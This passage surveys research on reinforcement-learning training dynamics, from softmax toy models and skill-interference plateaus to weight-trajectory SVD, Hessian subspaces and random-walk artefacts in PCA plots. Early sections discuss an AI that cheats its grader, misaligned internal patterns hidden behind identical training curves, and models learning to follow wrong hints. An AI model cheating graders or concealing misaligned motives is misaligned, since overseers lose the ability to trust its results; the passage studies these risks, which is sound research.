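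If the two good actions start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely. Geodesic also simulated training with sampled actions, using a rule that compares each sample's reward with the average of its group. Twenty runs from the same symmetric start ended with very different mixtures of the two good actions. Whichever action came up more often in the first few batches gained a small lead, which then grew. The final mixtures varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. Agents trained from different random seeds can therefore end with different policies without having learned different things about the environment.

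A higher starting probability can also outweigh a difference in reward. Geodesic describes an AI system that can attempt a set of tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat the grader, which always works. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 30% for the honest attempt, 5% for cheating and 65% for failing outright. The average reward is 0.29, so the honest attempt's parameter increases by 0.153 and cheating's by 0.036. The honest attempt's parameter therefore grows about four times as fast, even though honesty earns less reward on average than cheating.

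In Geodesic's simulations, policies with a low initial probability of cheating learned the honest solution first and cheating later. Once failures have disappeared, the reward gap between cheating and honesty is only 0.2. By the two-action formula, cheating then needs about 270 units of training time to climb from 1% to 50%, while the return stays near 0.8. This plateau does separate two strategies, and the path in parameter space turns there, whereas the two-action agent's path stayed straight.

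### Identical training curves, different behaviour later

Geodesic's last model replaces actions with internal ways of deciding, which Geodesic calls cognitive patterns. One pattern usually fails the task. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one have identical action probabilities in training and usually succeed there, but only the aligned one still usually succeeds in new situations. The agent has one softmax parameter per pattern, and training rewards only success.

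Since the aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward, the one that starts ahead increases its lead. Geodesic ran three initial splits and found the training curves indistinguishable, although the agents behaved differently in new situations. The formula gives identical curves only for mirror-image splits, such as 90/10 and 10/90. At the same success rate, an even split improves up to 25% more slowly than a very lopsided one. But the mirror-image runs still show that agents with identical training curves can behave differently, and these runs differ most after training.

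In this model, the parameters contain information that no record of behaviour in training could reveal. That is a good argument for recording weights, but it relies heavily on knowing which pattern each parameter belongs to. In a network, nobody knows in advance which combination of weights corresponds to which motive, or whether any does. Testing the agent in new situations would reveal the difference in motive without looking at the weights.

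Geodesic describes the models as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way. The post lists open questions that also apply to small agents: whether anything changes with more than three actions, how much depends on the softmax parameterisation, and what happens with several tasks at once. It also cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which reinforcement learning produced similar results, though in language models deliberately built as mixtures of policies.

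### Learning one thing at a time

What happens with two tasks is the subject of Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*. Their smallest example amounts to an agent with two rooms and two levers. The left lever pays in the first room and the right lever in the second. The policy has a separate parameter for each room, plus a shared bias toward the left lever. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each room, the first changes at this rate:

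$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2, \qquad \text{where } g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

The equation for the second room is the same with the subscripts swapped. The first term is the single-situation formula above. The second term comes from the shared bias, which training in the two rooms moves in opposite directions.

Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time in the first room and 10% in the second. Then *J*₁ rises at a rate of 0.069 while *J*₂ falls at a rate of 0.003, so the agent gets worse in the second room even though training covers both rooms equally. The first room's influence fades only when the agent has nearly solved it. By then the agent almost never picks the right lever in the second room, so it learns very slowly there. Training therefore plateaus near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the policy is not optimal.

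In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the runs that started from low performance passed through a plateau where total performance improved by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. The plateaus disappeared when the two rooms had separate parameters, which ended the competition between them, or when the agent chose levers at random during training, which kept giving it evidence about both rooms. Supervised learning on the correct answers had no plateaus either. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − *J* instead of *J*(1 − *J*), so the learning signal is strongest where performance is worst.

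With eight situations and eight actions, the agents typically learned around three of the situations before the first plateau. Most agents then learned the rest one at a time, and the plateaus grew roughly exponentially longer.

In this model, learning the first room moves the three parameters in the direction (1, 0, 1), where the last entry is the shared bias, and learning the second moves them in the direction (0, 1, −1). These directions are 120 degrees apart, so the path through weight space turns sharply near the plateau. The shared bias rises and then falls back, which gives it a high detour ratio. A plateau caused by saturation alone has neither the sharp turn nor the high detour ratio. Inferring the cause of a plateau from these features is less reliable, since a path in a real network can bend for many other reasons.

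Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that the plateaus seen in some Atari games come from interfering skills, such as picking up pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. They stress that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning. Averaging learning curves over many runs can also hide plateaus, because runs reach them at different times. For the mouse on the cheese grid, Elliott and colleagues instead attribute stages to a trade-off between regret and the complexity of the solution.

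### Hundreds of weights, two quantities

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) solved a model with many weights and many decisions per episode. At each step, the agent receives a list of random numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and goes left or right according to the sign of the sum. A second set of weights, the teacher, determines the correct choices, which the agent never sees. In the basic version, the agent gets a reward only if every decision in an episode is correct.

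When the number of weights is very large, two quantities describe the whole of training: the length of the agent's weight vector and its overlap with the teacher's. Together they give the cosine similarity ρ between the vectors, which fixes the probability *P* of a correct decision:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

For episodes of 12 decisions, the chance of a reward is *P* to the power 12:

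| Cosine similarity with the teacher | One decision correct | All 12 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 58% |

The return barely changes while the angle between the weights and the teacher shrinks from 90 to 60 degrees, and most of the visible improvement comes at the end. The overlap grows at a rate proportional to *P* to the power *T* − 1, where *T* is the number of decisions, so longer episodes produce longer plateaus. Simulations with 900 weights closely matched the equations. The same network has no such plateau when it is trained with supervised learning.

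So weights can show progress before the return does, but measuring that progress requires knowing the teacher's weights, and a real environment has no teacher. Researchers could also measure the same progress from behaviour by counting correct decisions, but only if they know which decisions are correct. They can know this in the mouse's environment, because the shortest routes to the cheese are easy to calculate.

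Patel and colleagues also varied the reward. A penalty for failed episodes shortens the initial plateau, because the agent learns from failures too. But if the penalty is large enough, training can settle at either a good or a bad solution, and from a random start it usually settles at the bad one. They call this the "hybrid-hard" phase, and they call the phase with a single end point "easy". A phase here is a range of reward settings, not a stage of training. The hybrid-hard range is smaller when episodes have 8 decisions instead of 13.

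A more lenient reward, which tolerates a few wrong decisions, speeds up early learning but leads to a less accurate agent. Patel and colleagues tested this prediction on a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent moves left or right to dodge projectiles. Agents trained with four lives learned faster at first, but those with one life eventually overtook them. A deep network learning Pong showed a similar trade-off.

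The Bossfight agents also had a simple policy network, with one weight for each of 6,720 pixel values, so Patel and colleagues could display the final weights as an image. Weights in the upper third of the image kept the agent centred under the enemy, those in the middle third made it dodge projectiles, and those in the lower third made it avoid asteroids. Agents with one life put more weight on dodging. The weights could not be read this directly if the network had hidden layers, because a weight would no longer correspond to a particular place on the screen.

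### From actions to traits

Recent work asks how common a general property of behaviour becomes during training, instead of following individual actions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call such a property a trait and give each possible output a score *s* for it. If ω is an output's new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of the two:

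$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A trait spreads if outputs that have it tend to gain probability, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. Soubki and colleagues trained a softmax table of 512 prompts with 16 actions each, and rewarded only the quality of the actions. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer.

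They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The equation tracked the change closely, but it is true by definition for traits of outputs, so the close fit mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate. Predicting ω before the update would require a theory of learning.

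*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, offers a speculative theory of that kind. It divides an AI system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and is used more often if it earns more reward than the other. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win because it works better from the start or because it improves quickly enough to catch up. If that reasoning carries over well between environments, adding environments favours it, even if it is very rare at first. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that the two approaches do not help each other.

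Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, extends this line of work. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it in several training set-ups for language models. Like the covariance formula, the framework concerns how often traits appear in a model's behaviour. It therefore can't be used to read strategies from a path through weight space, though it could help identify which changes in behaviour such a path should explain.

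### Assumptions that real networks break

The softmax models give each action its own parameter, so that actions affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to one. In a network, nearly every weight affects many situations. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update for this case, which without its noise and weighting terms is

$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \eta\,\pi_i \sum_j \pi_j K_{ij} A_j$$

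where η is the learning rate, *A*ⱼ is the advantage of output *j*, and *K*ᵢⱼ measures how much the gradients of outputs *i* and *j* overlap. If the overlap is large, success with one output also raises the probability of the other. An option that starts behind may then gain from the success of its rival, contrary to the simple rich-get-richer picture.

This sharing can have large effects. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports on models that choose between a familiar key and a hammer under various rules. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A table with separate parameters for every decision could not produce this rise if training compares attempts at the same decision, because when all the attempts use the key, their advantages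 cancel. But when the models' earlier training data contained very few switches to the hammer, reinforcement learning strengthened their existing preference for the key, which is much closer to what the simple models predict.

Another assumption is that actions do not affect what the agent encounters next. The agents in Geodesic and in Schaul and colleagues' work make one choice per episode. Patel and colleagues' agents make many, but their observations are independent random draws. But a mouse's moves determine which cells it sees, so none of these models can reproduce a plateau that arises because the mouse never visits the places where its policy is worst.

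Hidden layers further complicate the analysis. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) keep a two-layer policy network solvable by making it extremely wide and assuming that its outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. This assumption is reasonable only while the weights stay close to their starting values, which is not guaranteed in networks with 16 or 64 hidden units. Hidden layers can also cause plateaus without any reinforcement learning. Schaul and colleagues cite work by Saxe and colleagues in which linear networks with a hidden layer learned the patterns in a fixed data set one after another.

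A plateau in a real agent could therefore come from saturation, competition between skills, rare rewards or the layers themselves. Schaul and colleagues propose two control experiments to narrow this down. One changes the network's size or structure to reduce competition, and the other holds the training data fixed or takes more of it from other policies. If the plateau disappears in these experiments, interference between skills was probably the cause. Both require new training runs, since the original run's weights cannot show what would have happened with a different network or different data.

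## Measurements of whole training runs

No formula gives the weight trajectory of an agent that controls a simulated robot, so researchers have to record and measure it. *The Ladder in Chaos* follows the weights of policy networks over whole runs. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) follows the gradients that change the weights. In both papers, a few directions out of thousands account for a large share of what the researchers measured. If learning happens in a few directions, researchers might be able to work out what each one does, provided the directions are related to the agent's strategy.

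### How far each weight travels

*The Ladder in Chaos* covers ten tasks. In five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, TD3 agents controlled robots using numerical readings such as joint angles. In the other five, from the DeepMind Control Suite, agents saw only images and learned with RAD, a version of SAC that trains on altered copies of those images. The researchers ran each task three times and saved the policy network at intervals. The networks had two hidden layers and usually at least 100,000 parameters. The researchers left the image-processing layers out of the RAD measurements.

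The detour ratio compares the total distance a parameter travelled (its accumulated change) with the distance between its starting and final values (its final change).

Depending on the task, 10% to 40% of the parameters after the first layer accumulated little change. Nearly all first-layer parameters changed considerably more. Over a short window of recent training, even more parameters barely changed. The researchers suggest this could be "lazy training", in which a large network learns while most of its weights stay close to their starting values.

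The weights that did move took very indirect routes. The histograms of detour ratios extend to 300 for TD3 and 500 for RAD, even though the researchers excluded the least active fifth of the parameters and the most extreme ratios. They attribute the detours mainly to noisy gradients, which fits the poor gradient estimates that Ilyas and colleagues measured.

A high detour ratio can result from random movement alone. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a weight moves up or down by a fixed amount between checkpoints. After 2,000 checkpoints, roughly the number in the TD3 plots, half of such weights would have a ratio above 66. After 200 checkpoints, half would have a ratio above about 21. A ratio of several dozen is therefore expected for a weight with no consistent direction, and only a ratio well below that suggests steady movement.

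### Directions that advance and directions that oscillate

Following a single weight may also be the wrong approach, because a network's output depends on many weights together. Temporal SVD instead looks for combinations of weights. To measure how much of the weights' path lay in a few directions, the researchers calculated the leading directions' share of the sum of all singular values, separately for each layer and for the early, middle and late parts of training. Very few of the several hundred directions accounted for 50% to 80% of that sum. The concentration was strongest in the weights between the two hidden layers and increased later in training.

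Part of this result comes from the method itself. Temporal SVD doesn't subtract an average, so a network that never changed would score 100% on one direction. Concentration should rise whenever the weights change more slowly, whatever the agent is learning. The researchers attribute the late increase to slower improvement.

The policy's positions along these directions are more interesting. The position along the first direction advanced almost without reversing, while the positions along later directions went back and forth in waves, with generally higher frequencies for later directions. These are the detour ratios of the positions:

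| Task | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (TD3) | 1.00 | 2.86 | 6.26 | 5.61 | 15.09 |
| Hopper (TD3) | 1.01 | 2.76 | 5.68 | 5.94 | 12.89 |
| Walker2d (TD3) | 1.01 | 2.76 | 5.98 | 5.64 | 13.06 |
| Ant (TD3) | 1.02 | 2.68 | 5.29 | 5.24 | 12.32 |
| Cartpole-swingup (RAD) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 26.07 | 3.13 | 38.88 |
| Walker-walk (RAD) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1048.23 | 3.02 | 164.19 |

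The ratio of 1048 is so large because the policy ended almost where it started along that direction, not because it wandered a thousand times more than along neighbouring directions. A cosine wave that completes one full cycle has a final change of zero, so its detour ratio is infinite. Half a cycle gives a ratio of 1, and one and a half cycles give 3. The walker-walk values for directions 2 to 5 are close to the ratios for half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and two cycles, respectively.

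The ratios in the four TD3 rows also barely differ, even though a cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant need different movements. The waves therefore more likely come from something the runs share, such as the training algorithm or the decomposition itself, than from what each agent was learning. The random walks of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein support this explanation because they trace smooth curves too.

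*The Ladder in Chaos* notes that positions along the first two directions seem strongly correlated with performance. For the first direction, some correlation is expected, because the position and the agent's return both rise during training, and any two quantities that mostly rise over the same period are correlated. The steady advance along this direction could also mostly reflect growth in the weights, since no average was subtracted.

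For comparison, the researchers used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. They trained on one fixed set of recordings from HalfCheetah, using either Adam or plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent left many more weights nearly unchanged than Adam did. The positions along the SVD directions also looked different from those in reinforcement learning, with short bursts of oscillation that seemed to shrink over time. Changing the optimiser can therefore change how a weight trajectory looks, even when the data stay the same.

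### Rebuilding policies from a few directions

The researchers also tested whether the later directions matter for performance. They rebuilt each saved policy from only its leading directions and compared its return with the original's. They did this for RAD on three tasks where the highest possible return is 1,000. The table gives the average change in return for policies from the early part of training, with the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, in brackets:

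| Directions kept | Cartpole-swingup | Finger-spin | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +24 (44) | −62 (63) | +7 (85) |
| 2 | +27 (37) | +2 (7) | +61 (72) |
| 8 | +14 (33) | 0 (6) | +33 (55) |
| 128 | −2 (28) | +2 (6) | +13 (57) |

On average, policies rebuilt from two directions did at least as well as the originals, but individual policies could still change a lot. In the later part of training on finger-spin, one policy rebuilt from 128 directions lost 408 points.

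The improvements occur because the decomposition uses all the checkpoints from a stretch of training, so an early policy rebuilt from its leading directions contains information from later, better ones. Rebuilding also averages out some of the noise in individual updates.

When only one direction is kept, every rebuilt policy is the same set of weights multiplied by a different number. On cartpole-swingup, these scaled copies earned 24 points more than the originals on average. One set of weights can evidently perform reasonably well in place of many checkpoints, but it provides almost no information about how the policy changed from one checkpoint to the next.

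### Trimming and boosting during training

A stronger test is to change the path while the agent is still learning. The method in *The Ladder in Chaos*, called Policy Path Trimming and Boosting, works like this:

1. Save the policy after every 25 updates, and keep the latest 2,000 copies for TD3 or 1,000 for RAD.
2. At intervals, apply temporal SVD to these copies.
3. Rebuild the current policy from the leading 8, 16, 32 or 64 directions, which removes its movement along the others.
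4. Push it further along the first two directions, by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 times its movement over the saved window.
5. Continue training from the modified weights.

For example, if the position along the first direction went from 0.010 to 0.030 over the window, a boost of 0.5 would move it to 0.040. The test uses no information from later in training, because the window contains only past policies.

The final version of the paper reports these scores, averaged over six runs. Each score is the highest average test return reached up to that point in training:

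| Task | Steps | Original | Trimmed and boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (TD3) | 1 million | 10,548 | 11,103 |
| Hopper (TD3) | 1 million | 3,394 | 3,420 |
| Walker2d (TD3) | 1 million | 3,406 | 4,385 |
| Ant (TD3) | 1 million | 4,177 | 5,147 |
| Finger-spin (RAD) | 500,000 | 898 | 970 |
| Walker-walk (RAD) | 500,000 | 923 | 940 |
| Cartpole-swingup (RAD) | 500,000 | 836 | 860 |
| Cheetah-run (RAD) | 500,000 | 574 | 605 |

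The gains were largest on Walker2d and Ant, while the gain on Hopper was smaller than the variation between runs. On the RAD tasks, the method helped more early in training. After 100,000 steps, the score on walker-walk was 349 with the method and 210 without it.

These results suggest that an agent can lose most of its minor movements and still learn well. They are weaker evidence that useful learning happens along the major directions. The researchers chose the number of directions separately for each task and picked the size of the boost from three options, but left the original algorithms at their recommended settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The scores are also for trimming and boosting together. The researchers note that boosting resembles momentum and trimming resembles a partial reset of the network, and either could help for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the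 directions.

The tuning objection is less serious for a further test on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because the researchers used the same 64 directions and boost of 0.1 for all three games. With a variant of DQN, the average score rose from 11.0 to 25.4 on Seaquest, from 77.6 to 99.1 on Space Invaders and from 28.9 to 32.3 on Breakout. The researchers did not test tasks with rare rewards, such as a maze where the only reward is the cheese, and they warn that PPO may produce quite different paths.

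### Steep and flat directions

Schneider and colleagues studied PPO and SAC, but they looked at the gradient at particular moments in training. They asked whether it lies mostly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In a narrow ravine, the slope changes quickly across the ravine and slowly along the bottom. The Hessian is a table of a network's curvature, with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions. A small move along one of them changes the slope only along that same direction, and the matching eigenvalue is the rate of that change. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues point across the ravine.

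Take a loss with two weights:

$$L = 50x^2 + 0.5y^2$$

The curvature is 100 along *x* and 1 along *y*. At *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 1, the gradient is (10, 1). Its squared length is 101, and *x* contributes 100 of that, or 99%. But each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss, so when *x* reaches zero, half of the original loss remains, and only movement along *y* can remove it.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found this kind of concentration in supervised learning. After a short initial period, the gradient lay mostly in a few steep directions, about as many as there were classes, and these directions changed slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning itself might happen in the small subspace formed by all combinations of these directions.

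Reinforcement learning might have behaved differently, because the agent's data keep changing. Schneider and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on twelve simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. They estimated the curvature at each checkpoint, using a million fresh state-action pairs for PPO and the whole store of past experience, which holds up to a million, for SAC. SAC's actor has about 70,000 parameters, so its full Hessian would have 4.9 billion entries. They therefore used a method that finds the leading eigenvectors without constructing the full matrix.

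They then measured the share of the gradient *g* that lies in the 100 steepest directions:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Here *Pg* is the part of the gradient inside those directions. For randomly chosen directions, the expected share is 100 divided by the number of parameters. That is about 2% for PPO's actor and critic (around 5,000 parameters each), 0.14% for SAC's actor and 0.07% for SAC's critic.

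The measured shares were far above these levels for both algorithms. Much more of the critic's gradient than the actor's lay in the steep directions. SAC's actor often had a higher share than PPO's, especially early on, even though 100 directions are a much smaller part of its weight space. The researchers suspect this is because SAC reuses old experience, so its data change more slowly and its training is closer to supervised learning. For PPO, the share often rose after the agent had made the first 10% of its improvement. SAC's actor tended to have its highest share at the start.

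The gradient estimates used in training aligned with the steep directions slightly less well than precise estimates did, presumably because noise pushes them in all directions. The steep directions were still useful when the researchers estimated them from only 2,048 samples.

### How long the steep directions last

To measure stability, Schneider and colleagues took the 100 steepest directions after 100,000 environment steps and calculated how much of the later steep directions lay in the subspace they span. An overlap of 100% means both sets span the same subspace, and two random sets would overlap by 2% or less, as above. The overlap fell steadily but was still well above zero after another 400,000 steps. It was often higher for critics than for actors, particularly with SAC.

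In longer runs, SAC's overlap dropped slightly at 1.1 million steps. SAC stores only the latest million steps of experience, so at that point it discarded the last of the data from the original measurement. PPO does not store experience this way and showed no drop. The steep directions therefore depend partly on the situations in the training data, and a sudden change in them can come from the loss of old data rather than a new strategy.

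The researchers also trained 100 agents with random settings for each algorithm on two tasks. Most of these agents performed poorly, but the critic's gradient lay mainly in the steep directions in all of them. The same was true of SAC's actor under most settings, while PPO's actor varied more. Evidently, an agent's gradient can lie mainly in the steep directions even if the agent hasn't learned to do the task well.

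Steepness may explain why plots of return can look so dramatic. Sullivan and colleagues, cited by Schneider and colleagues, moved trained PPO policies along the policy gradient. The return rose at first and then dropped sharply, which did not seem to happen in random directions. If the gradient tends to point across a ravine, a slightly longer step would hit the other side.

### Most of the gradient, but not most of the learning

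The two-weight example suggests that the gradient need not point in the direction of long-term learning. If noise keeps pushing *x* away from zero, the gradient will keep pointing mostly across the ravine, although the long-term progress is along the bottom.

Several experiments in supervised learning support this. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), researchers trained a network normally and then restricted its updates to the steepest directions, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed only those directions from the updates, the loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. Training without the steep directions from the start could also reach good accuracy, but it often became unstable at high learning rates.

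*BSFA* (2025) reports a similar difference when training keeps both parts of each step. Changing the step size in the steep directions hardly affected the speed of training, while changing it in the remaining directions affected it strongly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the finding to training in which several workers train separate copies of a network and average them at intervals.

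These experiments used fixed data, so their results may not hold for agents. But they do show that the two kinds of low-dimensional structure should be treated separately. The leading directions of temporal SVD describe where the weights were and how they moved over a long stretch of training, while the steepest directions describe where the gradient points at one moment. In a ravine of the loss surface, the two can be perpendicular, so a researcher who interpreted only the steepest directions might study how the weights bounce between the walls and miss their progress along the floor.

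### Predicting where the weights will go

If training paths are regular enough, a program should be able to predict how they continue. In *Can We Optimize Deep RL Policy Weights as Trajectory Modeling?* (2025), Tang tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The system, TIPL, predicts the next policy from a sequence of past ones. It gets no observations, rewards or gradients.

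Tang trained 50 PPO agents with different random seeds on each of two tasks, InvertedPendulum and HalfCheetah. The policy networks for InvertedPendulum, a balancing task, had two hidden layers of 8 units (about 120 parameters), and those for HalfCheetah had two of 256 units (around 72,000). Tang saved 2,000 or 5,000 policies from each run, compressed them with temporal SVD, and trained a transformer to predict the next position along the leading directions. Tang then converted the predictions back into full sets of weights.

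When TIPL predicted further ahead, the error in the weights grew, but the error in the return stayed roughly the same. The returns of predicted and real policies also matched fairly well over ten prediction steps. Tang concludes that small differences in weights may not affect performance.

That is plausible, but the test is easy. InvertedPendulum training lasted 800,000 environment steps and HalfCheetah training 2 million, so evenly spaced copies would be 400 steps apart. A forecast ten copies ahead would then cover 0.5% of the InvertedPendulum run and 0.2% of the HalfCheetah run. A forecast of no change might have produced similar returns, but Tang does not report results for one. The experiment shows that TIPL can produce working policies close to recent ones, but not that it can predict a change of strategy.

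### Searching in small subspaces

Other recent work uses the concentration of gradients to improve training. Ou and Dümbgen (2026), in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?*, added a search stage to TD3. After a warm-up, their program applies SVD to recent actor gradients every 10,000 environment steps and keeps 15 directions from a weight space with over 100,000 dimensions. It tries 16 nearby policies in this subspace, then uses their returns and a pretrained prediction model to choose 16 more, one at a time. The best of these policies becomes the new starting point for TD3.

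The average final returns over five runs were:

| Task | TD3 | Random search in the subspace | Guided search in the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,624 | 9,686 | 9,863 |
| Ant | 5,280 | 5,387 | 5,608 |
| Humanoid | 5,128 | 5,245 | 5,351 |

The differences are modest, and on HalfCheetah the variation between runs was around 40% of the average. A fair comparison with plain TD3 would also have to count the experience used in the search. If each of the 32 trials in a round were a full HalfCheetah episode of 1,000 steps, one round would use more than three times as much experience as the training between rounds.

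Both kinds of search in this table used the gradient subspace, so the scores do not show whether 15 random directions would have worked as well. That comparison matters most for interpreting weights. The prediction model does offer some evidence that return varies predictably with the subspace's 15 coordinates, at least in the small neighbourhood that Ou and Dümbgen searched. Its top choice from a pool of 256 candidate policies was actually among the best 20% in 63.5% of cases.

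*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) introduces EQUIP, which builds a small subspace from the actor's recent gradients, measures the curvature inside it, and adjusts the next gradient to better balance upward-curving and downward-curving directions. Adding EQUIP to SAC sped up learning on average across six MuJoCo tasks. Like the search method, EQUIP needs directions that help raise the return, and it works equally well if nobody knows what those directions mean.

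### What a small number of directions says about strategy

The clearest evidence on meaning comes from *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026), which made the network's internal signals low-dimensional by inserting a fixed bottleneck between the part that processes observations and the part that outputs actions or predicted returns. The agent had to base every decision on the *k* numbers that passed through the bottleneck. This doesn't limit the path of the network's weights, so even an agent with *k* = 2 could have a complicated weight trajectory.

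Two numbers were enough for normal performance on classic control tasks, and one to three were enough on MinAtar. Larger Atari and robot tasks needed more, but still far fewer than the 256 or 512 features the networks normally use. On Humanoid, performance with eight numbers stayed about the same when the researchers changed the width of the preceding layer, which suggests that how many numbers are needed depends more on the task than on the size of the network.

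The decision-making part of the network received only two numbers, so Todorov and Sabatelli could plot all of its input. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm upward, the points lay along a thin curve. Predicted return changed smoothly along the curve, and the agent moved mostly toward the higher-value end during an episode. On Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, it kept returning to the same parts of the curve as it waited and crossed. Although the plots showed something about behaviour, Todorov and Sabatelli describe the structures as largely uninterpretable because the axes did not correspond to meaningful features of the environment. Directions in the weight space of an ordinary network are unlikely to be easier to interpret.

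Low-dimensional trajectories are also too common to identify a particular strategy. They appear across different robots and in agents that perform badly. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the weight changes of language models trained by reinforcement learning also contract toward a low-dimensional end point. In the softmax model with three actions, two directions describe the whole path regardless of what the agent learns.

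Behaviour can also change in complicated ways while the weights follow a simple path. Suppose the mouse's weights move along a straight line. At one point on the line, the network's top-ranked action may switch from "up" to "left" in a few cells, and further along it may change in hundreds of others. A researcher would have to run the policies at different points along the line to find these changes.

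The measurements give researchers a shorter list of things to test. A researcher can remove a direction from a policy, or move the policy along it, and see what changes. So far, the rebuilding tests have compared only returns, and two policies can get the same return while behaving differently. On the cheese grid, a researcher could instead compare all 14,520 rows of the original and rebuilt policies to see whether the mouse still takes the same route to the cheese.

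## Testing projections against a random walk

To check whether the waves in *The Ladder in Chaos* reflect learning, one can apply the same decomposition to a path that involves no learning, such as a random walk. If the same waves appear, they are weak evidence about learning.

The simplest such path is a random walk, in which every weight moves by a random amount at every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculated what PCA finds in one. If the walk is long and there are many more weights than steps, component *k* accounts for this share of the variance:

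$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Two directions therefore "explain" 76% of a path that has no preferred direction. After *t* of *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The walk moves from one side to the other along the first component without turning back, while it goes out and returns along the second. Plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. Someone who mistook this for a plot of an agent's training might look for a change of strategy at that point.

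### Why the curves are smooth

In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two random steps are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.01. Three steps of length 1 therefore run roughly along three edges of a cube, and the squared distance between any two points on the path is about the number of steps between them. All such walks with the same number of steps have nearly the same shape, apart from rotation. PCA depends only on the distances between points, so it gives nearly the same picture every time.

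These distances depend only on the gap in time, so the patterns PCA extracts are waves. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) gives the signal-processing argument for this and a short program that simulates 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions.

The slowest waves have the most variance because, when the steps are perpendicular and equally long, the squared movements along each component add up to the same total. A wave that reverses *k* times as often as the slowest one can therefore swing only 1/*k* as far, which gives it 1/*k*² of the slowest wave's variance. The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to 100%.

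One NIPS (2018) referee objected in a published review that the derivation takes its limits carelessly and that readers should trust it only qualitatively. Still, the formula closely matched a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The number of dimensions is a more practical limitation. The 114-parameter CartPole network has far fewer weights than a typical run has updates, so it is better to simulate its random walk than to use the formula. The pattern can still appear in few dimensions. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a post about misreading such plots, a walk of 250 points already looks suspiciously orderly in 25 dimensions.

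### The same shapes in trained networks

In *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, Lorch (2016) saw these shapes in small image classifiers. In every successful run, the projection onto the first component rose steadily, while the projection onto the second rose and then fell, usually turning around the halfway point. Some later components oscillated. Lorch suggested that the oscillations might come from momentum, since gradient descent with momentum behaves like a set of damped springs near an optimum. But a random walk's projections onto later components oscillate without momentum, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that adding momentum to a very long walk doesn't change the share of variance each component explains.

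*The purposeful drunkard* describes a similar mistake, which its author made with a program that takes random samples of a network's weights. Every other measurement indicated that the sampler was stable, but its PCA plot showed orderly curves, and the author concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden direction. Simulated random walks later produced similar curves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined real training runs, including one of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, its plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger. Adding a steady drift to a random walk has this effect, because the drift dominates the first component and leaves the others unchanged. The network was nevertheless learning, and by the end of training it classified 71% of its test images correctly. Noise can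 evidently account for most of such a plot while a small drift improves the network.

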